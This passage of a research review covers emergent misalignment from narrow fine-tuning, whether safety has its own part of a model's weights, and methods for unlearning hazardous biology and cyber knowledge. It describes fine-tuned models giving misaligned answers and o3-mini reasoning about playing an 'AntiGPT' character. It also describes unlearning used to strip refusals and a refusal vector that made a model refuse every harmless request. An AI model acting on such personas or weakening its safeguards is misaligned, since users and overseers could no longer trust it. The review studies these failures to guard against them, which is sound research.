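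Minegishi and colleagues start from the usual assumption that an activation *h* is a sum of feature directions multiplied by their strengths. They suppose that fine-tuning on insecure code pushes the activation along the direction *u* of the insecure-code feature by some amount *α*:

Δ*h* ≈ *α u*

The readout of any other feature, with direction *t*, then changes by

*t* · Δ*h* ≈ *α* (*t · u*)

This is the same formula as for leakage from steering, with *t · u* as the cosine similarity, except that the push comes from training. Minegishi and colleagues call this gradient spillover, after the gradient. The gradient is the calculation used in training to find which changes would reduce the model's errors.

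The derivation skips a step, because training changes weights and not activations. The training examples are all code, while the malicious answers come in reply to messages like "hey I feel bored". Suppose a layer computes *h* = *W x* from an input *x*, and that one training step changes *W* so as to push *h* along *u*. The change to *W* is proportional to *u x*ᵀ, so on a different input *x*′ it moves the output by an amount proportional to (*x · x*′) *u*. The toxic readout on the new input therefore changes in proportion to

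(*x · x*′)(*t · u*)

The effect depends on two overlaps, one between the features and one between the layer's inputs. If the inputs for code and for small talk were at right angles, training the layer on one would not affect its output on the other, however close the features were.

There is some evidence that the effect of narrow fine-tuning on other prompts depends on how much their activations overlap with those of the training prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on narrow datasets and compared activations on the training prompts with activations on test prompts. The more the two sets of activations overlapped before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them. Activations from before fine-tuning also predicted 22% to 52% of the variation across prompts in how well aligned the answers were after fine-tuning.

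The derivation also describes a single gradient step, whereas training takes many steps and recalculates the gradient at each one. If strengthening the toxic feature made the insecure code less likely, later steps would weaken the feature again, so spillover can build up only if the toxic feature doesn't interfere with the training task.

### Measurements in five models

Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned each model twice, once on insecure code and once on secure code. One insecure example lets every user of the computer read and change a file, while a secure one lets only the owner read it. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

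To measure the geometry, they used published sparse autoencoders. They made three lists of 100 latents each, choosing those whose activity correlated best with the label "insecure", with the label "secure", and with toxic text. Their similarity score averages the highest cosines between latents in a code list ("insecure" or "secure") and latents in the toxic list.

| Model | Secure code, similarity to toxic | Insecure code, similarity to toxic | Misaligned outputs after secure code | Misaligned outputs after insecure code |
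|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

None of the models gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning. In every model, the latents for insecure code were closer to the toxic latents than the latents for secure code were, and fine-tuning on insecure code caused more misalignment. Incorrect advice gave similar results in Gemma 2 2B, where the similarity to toxic latents was 0.254 for health advice, 0.270 for career advice and 0.280 for legal advice, compared with about 0.05 for correct advice in each domain.

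The similarity score doesn't predict how misaligned a model becomes. Llama 3.1 8B has by far the highest score but the second-fewest misaligned outputs, while GPT-OSS-20B has the second-lowest score and the second-most outputs. Across the five models, the correlation between the score and the number of misaligned outputs is about 0.03. Minegishi and colleagues point to the Gemma family, where both fall as the models get larger. But that is only three models, and larger models differ in many other ways. Subtracting the misaligned outputs that secure code caused also changes the order, leaving 41 for the 2B model, 47 for the 9B and 6 for the 27B. With incorrect advice, the 9B model gave more misaligned answers than the 2B model in all three domains.

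The results for different datasets within Gemma 2 2B are more encouraging. Insecure code has the lowest similarity and caused 97 misaligned outputs, while the three kinds of bad advice have higher similarities and caused between 297 and 419. This comparison is fairer because it holds the model fixed, but it has only four data points.

Secure code is a problem for the spillover account. Its latents are barely closer to the toxic ones than chance predicts, yet training on it produced 56 misaligned outputs in Gemma 2 2B, more than half as many as insecure code did, so something other than closeness to toxic latents must have caused them. The test itself may be part of the problem. Domingues and colleagues point out that small sets of questions give unstable results and can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. With a benchmark of 3,202 items, they found almost no emergent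 misalignment in models trained on harmless versions of the same data.

### Chance matches and shared latents

The similarity score is the best match in a list of 100, so it would be above zero even for unrelated directions. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.021. The best of 100 such matches averages about 2.5 times that, or 0.05. For the other four models, the same calculation gives 0.04 to 0.05. The secure-code scores are therefore close to what chance would produce, except perhaps in GPT-OSS-20B, while the insecure-code scores are clearly higher.

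The higher scores might still not come from neighbouring features. If the same latent appears in both the insecure list and the toxic list, its best match is itself, with a cosine of 1. Suppose *k* of the 100 insecure latents are also on the toxic list and the rest match only at the chance level of 0.05. The average is then

(*k* × 1 + (100 − *k*) × 0.05) / 100

which reaches 0.209 when *k* is about 17. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 27 shared latents would be enough.

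If the lists were random picks from the 16,000 or so latents in Gemma's dictionary, they would share fewer than one on average, but the way they were made could produce more overlap. The researchers showed the model each piece of code followed by an instruction to classify it as insecure or secure, and recorded the latents at the last token. A latent that represents "this content is bad" could be active there for both insecure code and toxic text. It would not be on the secure list, because it would be less active for secure code. Such latents would therefore raise the insecure score and leave the secure score near chance, as the table shows.

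The descriptions of the latents give some evidence against this. In Gemma 2 2B, the toxic latents together promote swear words, while the insecure ones promote programming terms such as "AccessFile" and "sendFile". Automatic descriptions of eight insecure latents cover topics such as user permissions and file paths, and nothing toxic. But eight latents are too few to rule out 17 shared ones among a hundred. Counting the latents that appear in both lists, or recalculating the score without them, would settle the question.

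If many latents turn out to be shared, insecure code and toxic text would still have something in common inside the model, but it would be a single feature with two uses rather than two features with similar directions.

It is also unclear whether these toxic latents are the ones behind the misalignment. When the fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B misbehaved, it said that women should not hold power, or that as ruler of the world it would start a cult, and neither answer contains swearing. Minegishi and colleagues found that the model's activations on the test questions moved towards both the insecure and the toxic latents during training, while misaligned outputs became more common. But some third change could have caused all of these, and Minegishi and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational. They have not moved the features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment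 changes. Cosine similarity also predicted side effects poorly in the steering experiments.

### Filtering the training data

The closest thing to an intervention is an experiment in which Minegishi and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, then removed half of the examples in different ways before fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B. Perplexity in the table measures how badly the model predicts insecure code, so a higher value means it has learned less of the task.

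| Training data | Misaligned outputs | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
| Half removed by a language-model judge | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half closest to toxic latents removed | 57 | 1.760 |

Removing the examples closest to the toxic latents cut misaligned outputs by about a third. In Gemma 2 9B, it cut them from 62 to 27, while removing random examples cut them only to 53. Using the judge to choose which examples to remove left just two more misaligned outputs than using the latents, a difference well within noise. The judge was also told to look for violence, sexual content and criminal planning, and to ignore code that was merely buggy, which describes a lot of insecure code.

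The geometric filter may have kept many insecure examples and removed the ones most likely to cause misalignment, as the theory would predict. Alternatively, it might work simply by removing insecure code, since training the same model on secure code alone produced 56 misaligned outputs, almost exactly the number left after filtering. In that case, any method of spotting insecure code would work, and closeness to toxic latents would not matter. But a model that had seen hardly any insecure code should predict it worse than one that had seen half of the original examples, and perplexity was slightly better after geometric filtering than after random removal. Perplexity is only a rough measure of how much insecure code is left, though, because secure and insecure programs share most of their text.

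### Persona features

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment differently. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from a middle layer of GPT-4o, then compared each latent's average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most. Steering with ten of these caused a lot of misalignment while at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

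The strongest of the ten latents is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine represent sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

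In this account, a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. A character who gives bad advice about everything will also give bad advice about cars. Fine-tuning on bad car advice therefore strengthens that character, because doing so makes the training answers more likely. This also strengthens the character's other habits.

The two accounts differ on whether the harmful feature helps with the training task. In the spillover account, it doesn't need to help, and it grows only because its direction overlaps with that of another feature. In the persona account, it does help, so it would grow even if the two directions were orthogonal. Both mechanisms could also operate together. A high cosine similarity between the directions doesn't show which mechanism is responsible, because text in which malicious characters give bad advice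 might well have given both features similar directions before fine-tuning.

Some of Wang and colleagues' other results fit the persona account better. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. In Gemma 2 2B, latents for correct health advice have only chance-level similarity to toxic ones, so pushing activations along them should hardly strengthen or weaken toxic features. If GPT-4o is similar, a return to its usual helpful character would explain why health advice undoes the effects of insecure code, but spillover would not.

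Emergent misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains little information about how to misbehave, which suggests training drew on something the model already represented. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or a character called AntiGPT.

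The toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, though the model's answers were still fine. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A threshold like this could help explain why similarity and misalignment don't match across models. Spillover might strengthen harmful features in all of them but have visible effects only in those that cross the threshold.

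The toxic persona is probably only part of the explanation. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that the latent that weakened most in misaligned models was associated with the ordinary assistant, and that steering with it brought misalignment below 1%. The weakening of the assistant persona may therefore matter as much as the strengthening of the toxic one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained on insecure code answer quite differently from base models playing toxic characters, and interprets this as a sign that the fine-tuned models' ability to represent characters at all has broken down.

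The choice of latents can also favour the persona account. Wang and colleagues selected theirs by the effect of steering and interpreted them afterwards, which makes their selection fairly safe from this bias. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) picked latents by hand from a ranked list, giving priority to descriptions that mention jailbreaks, toxic content or a mocking tone. That procedure would tend to find toxic personas whether or not they were the main cause of the misalignment.

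In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) provide further causal evidence from a different model, Qwen 2.5 32B. They found a persona direction in this model and added it to a model with the same original training but without the harmful fine-tuning. The second model became broadly misaligned, though only 2.8% of its answers were affected. They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and found that whether fine-tuning uses this direction depends on the training method. Both methods can start from the same model, with the same overlaps between its features, so the initial geometry alone can't determine the outcome.

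### General and narrow solutions

A model could learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave normally, but this doesn't usually happen. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They trained models on harmful medical advice and added a KL divergence penalty for changes to their behaviour in other domains. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally, according to the researchers' forum post about the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*.

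The narrow solution therefore exists and has its own linear representation. Soligo and colleagues compared it with the general solution that training finds without the penalty. The general solution had a lower loss, meaning it predicted the training answers better, and small disturbances damaged it less. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary text. Different harmful datasets led to the same general direction.

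A reader of the forum post suggested that a general change of personality is simpler for the model to learn than misbehaving only on medical questions, which requires it to connect its behaviour to the topic of the prompt. The training data contains only medical questions, so it doesn't reward learning that connection.

The lower loss is evidence against spillover as the main cause. If general misalignment were only a by-product of overlapping directions, we would not expect it to improve predictions of the training answers, whereas the persona account does predict an improvement. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the penalty that produced the narrow solution may also have kept it from fitting the training data as closely.

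Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions in another way, by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They found no strong case in which a model learned the task equally well and stayed much better aligned elsewhere. Models generally became more harmful as they fitted the narrow data more closely. They acknowledge that other training schedules might lead to solutions they missed.

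Models can apparently learn a narrow task without using directions for general misalignment. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment in which Casademunt and colleagues ablated misalignment directions throughout fine-tuning. The models still learned the task, and emergent misalignment fell tenfold. These directions may still make the task easier to learn.

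It is less certain how stable these directions are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment depended heavily on superficial properties of the training data. Response length explained much of the apparent immediate recovery from a few good examples. With response lengths evened out, models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. The study found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

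### Safety subspaces in the weights

A developer might try to keep fine-tuning from accidentally damaging a model's safety by protecting the part of the weights responsible for safety. This works only if that part is distinct from the rest. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

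Researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which had learned to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Singular value decomposition splits this difference into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change lies along each. If safety had its own subspace, the top directions should contain much of it. Harmful fine-tuning should then change the weights mainly within those directions, while training on mathematics should mostly avoid them.

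The share of the weight change that fell within the top directions was about the same for harmful data as for mathematics. The top directions were more influential than random ones for both kinds of training. In one experiment, 20% of the training data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. The table shows Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K and its harmfulness score, from 1 to 5, when the researchers kept only part of the resulting weight change.

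| Part of the weight change kept | GSM8K accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 |
| Within a random half of the directions | 52% | 1.68 |
| Within the top half of the alignment directions | 55% | 1.80 |
| All | 60% | 2.16 |

Keeping more of the change from fine-tuning improved math performance but also increased harmfulness. Removing the alignment directions reduced both, so it did not target only the harm.

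Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different weight changes. The directions from harmful training overlapped most with those from training on mathematics, not with the reverse of alignment, even though reversing alignment also makes a model less safe. The researchers conclude that these are the directions along which a model learns most effectively, whatever it is learning. Similarly, activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with activations from harmless prompts.

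This is good evidence against a large, separate region for safety, but weaker evidence against small ones. In a comparison of two 200-dimensional subspaces, a single direction contributes at most 0.005 to an overlap score that runs from 0 to 1. Refusal depends heavily on one direction in activation space, so this method would hardly detect it.

Researchers do find some separation when they look for individual weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, estimated how much each weight contributed to the answers of a model trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. They excluded weights that were also important for ordinary tasks and set the remaining top-ranked ones to zero in the original model. When they then fine-tuned this model on the bad advice, it still learned to give the advice but became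 less misaligned in general than it did with those weights intact. Weights found with one kind of advice often protected against another. Removing random weights, or the weights involved in answering harmful requests, had no such effect.

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* also found that different harmful datasets change the weights in similar directions. That alone doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, because harmless training might change the weights in many of the same directions. Orgad and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, since they removed something that general misalignment needed and the narrow task did not. But a small set of weights can strongly affect behaviour without forming a subspace that stands out in the overall weight change. The narrow and general features in these models may overlap, but not enough to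 make them inseparable.

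## Can dangerous knowledge be removed without losing the knowledge next to it?

Unlearning means removing chosen knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, from a trained model. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning the model on two sets of text, one that it should forget and one that it should retain. No method can separate two uses of exactly the same knowledge, but most of biology has nothing to do with weapons, so in principle a model could lose the dangerous part and keep the rest.

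Researchers have long suspected that unlearning does more damage when the dangerous and benign knowledge are entangled, meaning that they share structure inside the model. Earlier tests varied the data or the unlearning method, but either change could have affected the damage for reasons other than entanglement. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and method fixed and varied the model.

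### Training models with different degrees of separation

The researchers trained six small language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. About 3.7% of the text came from articles on biology, the subject they wanted to remove from the models later.

Shilov and colleagues developed gradient masking in 2025 to confine a subject to a removable part of a model. Wybitul and colleagues used it to separate biology from everything else. In each of their model's 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. When the model trained on a biology article, the whole model contributed to the prediction, but only the reserved part could change, so the model had to store whatever it learned there. On a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without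 it. The model trained normally on the remaining articles, which could change every part of it.

One of the six models had no masking, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training, or for all of it. The more masking a model had, the further its activations on biology articles were from its activations on other articles, by three measures. Most of the change came between the 40% and 60% models.

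The usual next step is to delete the reserved part. Wybitul and colleagues left it in place to see how ordinary unlearning methods would perform without information about how the models had been trained.

### The cost of forgetting biology

Researchers have tried three methods of removing a model's biology knowledge while keeping its other knowledge. Weighted gradient ascent trains the model to predict biology text worse and other text better. Weight divergence regularisation trains the model on the other text while pushing its weights away from their starting values. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes activations on biology text towards random directions and holds activations on other text in place.

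The table compares the most separated models with the one that had no masking. Each comparison is at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in prediction error on biology text. At that point, the model typically gives each correct token about a third less probability than before. "Adjacent subjects" are medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science.

| Unlearning method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to adjacent subjects |
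|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |
| Representation misdirection | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The difference between the two weight divergence results is within the margin of error, so the good evidence comes from the other two methods. Representation misdirection also had an exception, the model with only 20% masking, which did about as well as the most separated models.

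Knowledge of adjacent subjects is harder to preserve than knowledge of unrelated ones, and preserving it matters more in practice. A developer who removes knowledge of dangerous viruses will want the model to stay good at medicine. Unlearning damaged knowledge of adjacent subjects more, partly because they are closer to biology and partly because the text that the methods tried to preserve did not include them. Separation still helped a lot with gradient ascent. With representation misdirection, the damage was so small in every model that Wybitul and colleagues could not tell whether separation made a difference.

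They caution that masking changes how a model trains, so it may affect more than entanglement. Gradient masking is meant to concentrate a subject in a few parameters, and unlearning might do less damage simply because it has fewer parameters to change. They also trained only one model at each level of masking, and all six were tiny by current standards.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from larger models trained in the normal way. Making a model forget some people, brands or concepts lowered its scores on others with overlapping representations by an average of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 when the forgotten items were random.

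The experiment also separated all of biology from everything else. Developers need to separate a small amount of dangerous biology from the rest of the subject, and no one has shown that masking would work as well for that.

### Leaving out what facts have in common

Most developers have to work with an existing model. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning usually fails because it changes representations that are too general. To forget that the capital of France is Paris, a model has to make "Paris" a less likely answer. It can do this by losing the fact, but also by losing some of its general concept of a capital. In a small Llama model, an update against this fact weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the Paris fact. It weakened facts about salt and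 diamonds by about 10%.

The cause is the same overlap between a layer's inputs that helps fine-tuning spread from one topic to another. For a single token, with activation *x* entering the layer and gradient *g* coming back to it, the similarity between the updates for two facts is

cos(*x*, *x*′) × cos(*g*, *g*′)

Sondej and Yang found that the activations for different facts were very similar, and the gradients somewhat less so. If the activations have a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the gradients 0.88, the updates have a cosine similarity of 0.84.

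The CIR method removes the shared part before computing the update. For each MLP, it finds the average activation and the 24 directions along which activations vary most, then subtracts the activations' components along all of these. It does the same for the gradients with 36 directions. Suppose the activations for two facts are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.99. Removing the shared first component leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles, so an update for one fact no longer affects the other.

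CIR is also a form of orthogonalisation, but the developer does not have to list the features to protect, because the method assumes that anything common across many texts is irrelevant to the fact in question.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. They stopped unlearning once the model's prediction error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Two older methods had almost no effect within that limit, so Sondej and Yang allowed them a rise of 3%. They then retrained each model on other facts from the same field to see whether the forgotten ones would come back. After retraining, the remaining drop in accuracy on biology questions was 80 times larger with CIR than with the better of the older methods, and on cybersecurity questions it was 30 times larger.

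Ratios this large reflect the weakness of the older methods as much as the strength of CIR. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points, so a ratio of 80 means that the older method's lasting effect was at most 1.25 points. Sondej and Yang also report that CIR does 30 times less damage to general performance, but this is just the ratio of the two limits they set. Still, CIR did much better even though its limit was much stricter.

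Sondej and Yang also found that forgetting tends to last when it does little damage to other knowledge. In 50 unlearning runs, most of what a model forgot before its error on the text to be retained had risen by 0.1% stayed forgotten after retraining, while what it forgot later usually came back. They think the later forgetting comes from damage to general representations, which retraining on any related text can repair. If so, removing knowledge thoroughly and protecting the knowledge near it both require a precise update, so developers do not have to choose between them.

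However, error on Wikipedia text is a weak test of nearby knowledge, because a model could become noticeably worse at immunology while its average error there hardly changed. The experiment also covered only a few hundred facts, and Sondej and Yang estimate that removing all the dangerous knowledge in these two fields would involve orders of magnitude more. CIR is also unsuited to removing tendencies such as deceptiveness. The representations behind a tendency may be common in ordinary text, and CIR would then exclude them from removal.

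### Protecting the harmless half of a pair

Dual-use fields, where the same expertise has harmless and harmful applications, are especially difficult because harmless and harmful questions share so much vocabulary. For example, testing a security patch and exploiting the flaw it fixes involve many of the same terms. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) uses about 2,600 pairs of harmless and harmful questions from the same fields to try to protect the harmless ones directly.

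The method records a layer's activations on the harmless questions and finds the directions *V* that contain 95% of their squared length. It then restricts any change to the layer's weights to the remaining directions:

Δ*W*′ = Δ*W* (*I* − *V V*ᵀ)

An activation that lies entirely within the protected directions gives the same output after the edit as before it. In the late attention layers that Ronchetti edited, these directions took up about 8% of the dimensions on average, leaving the other 92% open to editing. The method can remove dangerous knowledge only if a good part of it lies in those remaining dimensions.

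The table shows percentages before and after the version of the method that uses fine-tuning. Guessing would score 25% on both WMDP and MMLU.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | WMDP (cybersecurity) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
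| Granite 4.2 3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

Qwen answered far fewer harmful requests but kept nearly all of its hazardous knowledge. Ronchetti acknowledges that the method mostly steers models towards refusing. This would explain why it had no effect on SmolLM3, which almost never refused even before it was applied.

Granite is the only one of the four that lost much hazardous knowledge, and the loss was hardly selective. Its margin above guessing fell by 77% on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, and by 73% on MMLU, which tests general knowledge.

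All four models still answered at least 99.8% of the harmless questions in the pairs. This figure counts any answer that isn't a refusal, correct or not. Granite's MMLU score shows how much knowledge a model can lose while still answering questions. So there is no direct evidence that the method preserves harmless knowledge in dual-use fields.

Ronchetti also reports that Qwen did not regain its hazardous knowledge during 100 steps of retraining, but it had lost only about one percentage point, so there was almost nothing to regain. The study does not compare the method with CIR or representation misdirection.

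### Side effects on unrelated behaviour

Unlearning can also change behaviour unrelated to the forgotten subject. Representation misdirection normally pushes activations towards a random vector. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random vector with one for a particular concept, such as refusal, truthfulness or positive sentiment. The table shows the results of using these concept vectors to make Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

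| Target vector | WMDP | MMLU | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 58.7 | 63.8 | 3.8 |
| Random | 34.0 | 62.7 | 4.8 |
| Refusal | 31.8 | 62.5 | 100.0 |

The random and refusal vectors worked about equally well by the two standard measures, but the refusal vector made the model useless by causing it to refuse every harmless request. Other vectors had milder effects, some of them beneficial. For example, a truthfulness vector raised Mistral 7B's scores on TruthfulQA.

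The text to be forgotten was about biology and cybersecurity, and the method was meant to keep activations on Wikipedia text unchanged. Its push on activations must still have affected ordinary requests, presumably because their activations overlap with those on the text to be forgotten.

With a random vector, the side effects were mostly small, as expected, since a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given concept. In one of the exceptions, Mistral 7B failed to give a valid answer for 93% of the positive film reviews it had to classify, though it had answered all of them validly before the run.

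A related method removes a concept's direction from activations on the text to be forgotten. It cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 2% while also lowering its score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. A developer who checked only for hazardous knowledge would think this model had become safer. Dang and colleagues warn that someone could misuse unlearning this way to weaken safeguards.

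### Hidden or removed?

Dang and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods may mask knowledge without erasing it. This problem seems common. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

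According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of the models had scored close to 25% on the usual version of the test, no better than guessing.

Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports a similar gap in a controlled study. Standard tests suggested that models had forgotten information, but more demanding tests showed they still had it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods fail after only a few steps of fine-tuning designed to undo them, and gives this as its main reason for looking at the training data instead.

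A method that only blocks access to dangerous knowledge can easily leave nearby knowledge intact, because it removes nothing. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, representation misdirection did about a hundred times less damage to unrelated subjects than weight divergence did. Misdirection might be more precise, or it might only hide the model's knowledge of biology. The researchers measured forgetting by the model's error on biology text, which rises whether the knowledge is removed or hidden. Their results therefore show that entanglement increases the collateral damage from suppressing knowledge. It probably also increases the damage from true removal, but they did not test this.

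Suppressing dangerous knowledge adds one more obstacle to misuse when a company runs the model on its own servers, because users cannot change the weights. It offers much less protection when the weights are public, since anyone can then retrain the model.

### Separating knowledge during training

The alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge separate from the start. The simplest way is to filter it out of the training data. But filtering produces a single model with fixed abilities, so a developer who wants one version for the public and another for vetted virologists has to train two models, which is extremely expensive for frontier models.

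Gradient masking avoids this. In the original version by Shilov and colleagues, the developer uses masking throughout training, then deletes the reserved part and the knowledge in it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a later method developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM adds a separate group of neurons to every layer for each dual-use subject. When the model trains on virology text, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology neurons change.

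One experiment with GRAM covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. The developer can keep or delete each subject's group independently, so a single training run yields 16 different models. Deleting a group removed the ability about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, with no loss of general performance. Retraining on a small amount of harmful data restored the knowledge no more easily than it did after filtering. An unlearning method applied to a finished model was much easier to reverse. GRAM matched filtering at all seven model sizes tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

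These results are much better than any reported for unlearning, but the developer has to choose the subjects and label the text before training begins. If a new danger becomes apparent afterwards, the model has no separate part for it that can be deleted, so the developer can only try unlearning or train the model again.

The general part of the model also learns nothing from the separated text. A virology paper may contain a good deal of ordinary cell biology and statistics, and deleting the virology neurons removes whatever the model learned only from such papers. Anthropic found no general loss, but it measured how well the models predicted text and did not test them on practical tasks, so a small loss in medicine or immunology could go unnoticed.

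Removing a model's knowledge of virology prevents it from helping with vaccines as well as weapons, so the developer still has to decide who gets the version that includes that knowledge. Anthropic also cautions that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either filtering or GRAM to separate them cleanly.

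## Is superposition the cause of these overlaps?

Superposition is a common explanation for why editing one behaviour changes another, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, and *SteeringSafety*, by Siu and colleagues, both caution that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Overlap could also come from related meanings, a poorly estimated vector, or one mechanism with two uses. In autumn 2026, several studies gave new reasons to doubt that models crowd unrelated features together as much as researchers had assumed.

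### What crowding predicts

If crowding causes the overlaps, a model should represent more features than it has dimensions, and a decoder should be able to recover them. Most overlaps should be small, around 1/√*d* in a model with *d* dimensions, and should shrink as models get wider. Which features overlap should also be largely arbitrary. A network could arrange thousands of unrelated features in many equally good ways, so two models trained separately should have different accidental overlaps.

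Overlaps far above 1/√*d* would count against crowding as the cause. So would overlaps that match human judgements of meaning across model families, or evidence that small networks respond to a lack of room by representing fewer, broader concepts. The theory also assumes that activations are sums of features, so any case where they are not would be a problem for it.

Polysemantic neurons do not test these predictions, because they can arise without any overlap between features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues that comes closer to testing them. In the early layers of some small language models, single neurons responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, adding the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from other word combinations. A feature spread over shared neurons should behave this way,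 but Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons.

### The case for clean neurons

The most direct challenge came in October 2026 from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to produce. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no second published example.

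Cammarata also retrained this image model, InceptionV1, with ordinary improvements to its architecture. Nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, and the model remained broadly interpretable across a 300-fold range of sizes. A neuron that covered many kinds of car in smaller versions split into neurons for specific cars in larger ones.

This complicates the evidence from model size. Larger chat models lost less on TruthfulQA when researchers removed their refusal direction. Crowding would predict this, but more specific features in larger models could also explain it. If a small model has one explosives feature covering both bombs and quarrying, and a larger model has a separate feature for each, the larger model would be easier to edit cleanly even if neither model crowded unrelated features together.

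For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in a current model can take positive or negative values, so it can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". In these audits, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

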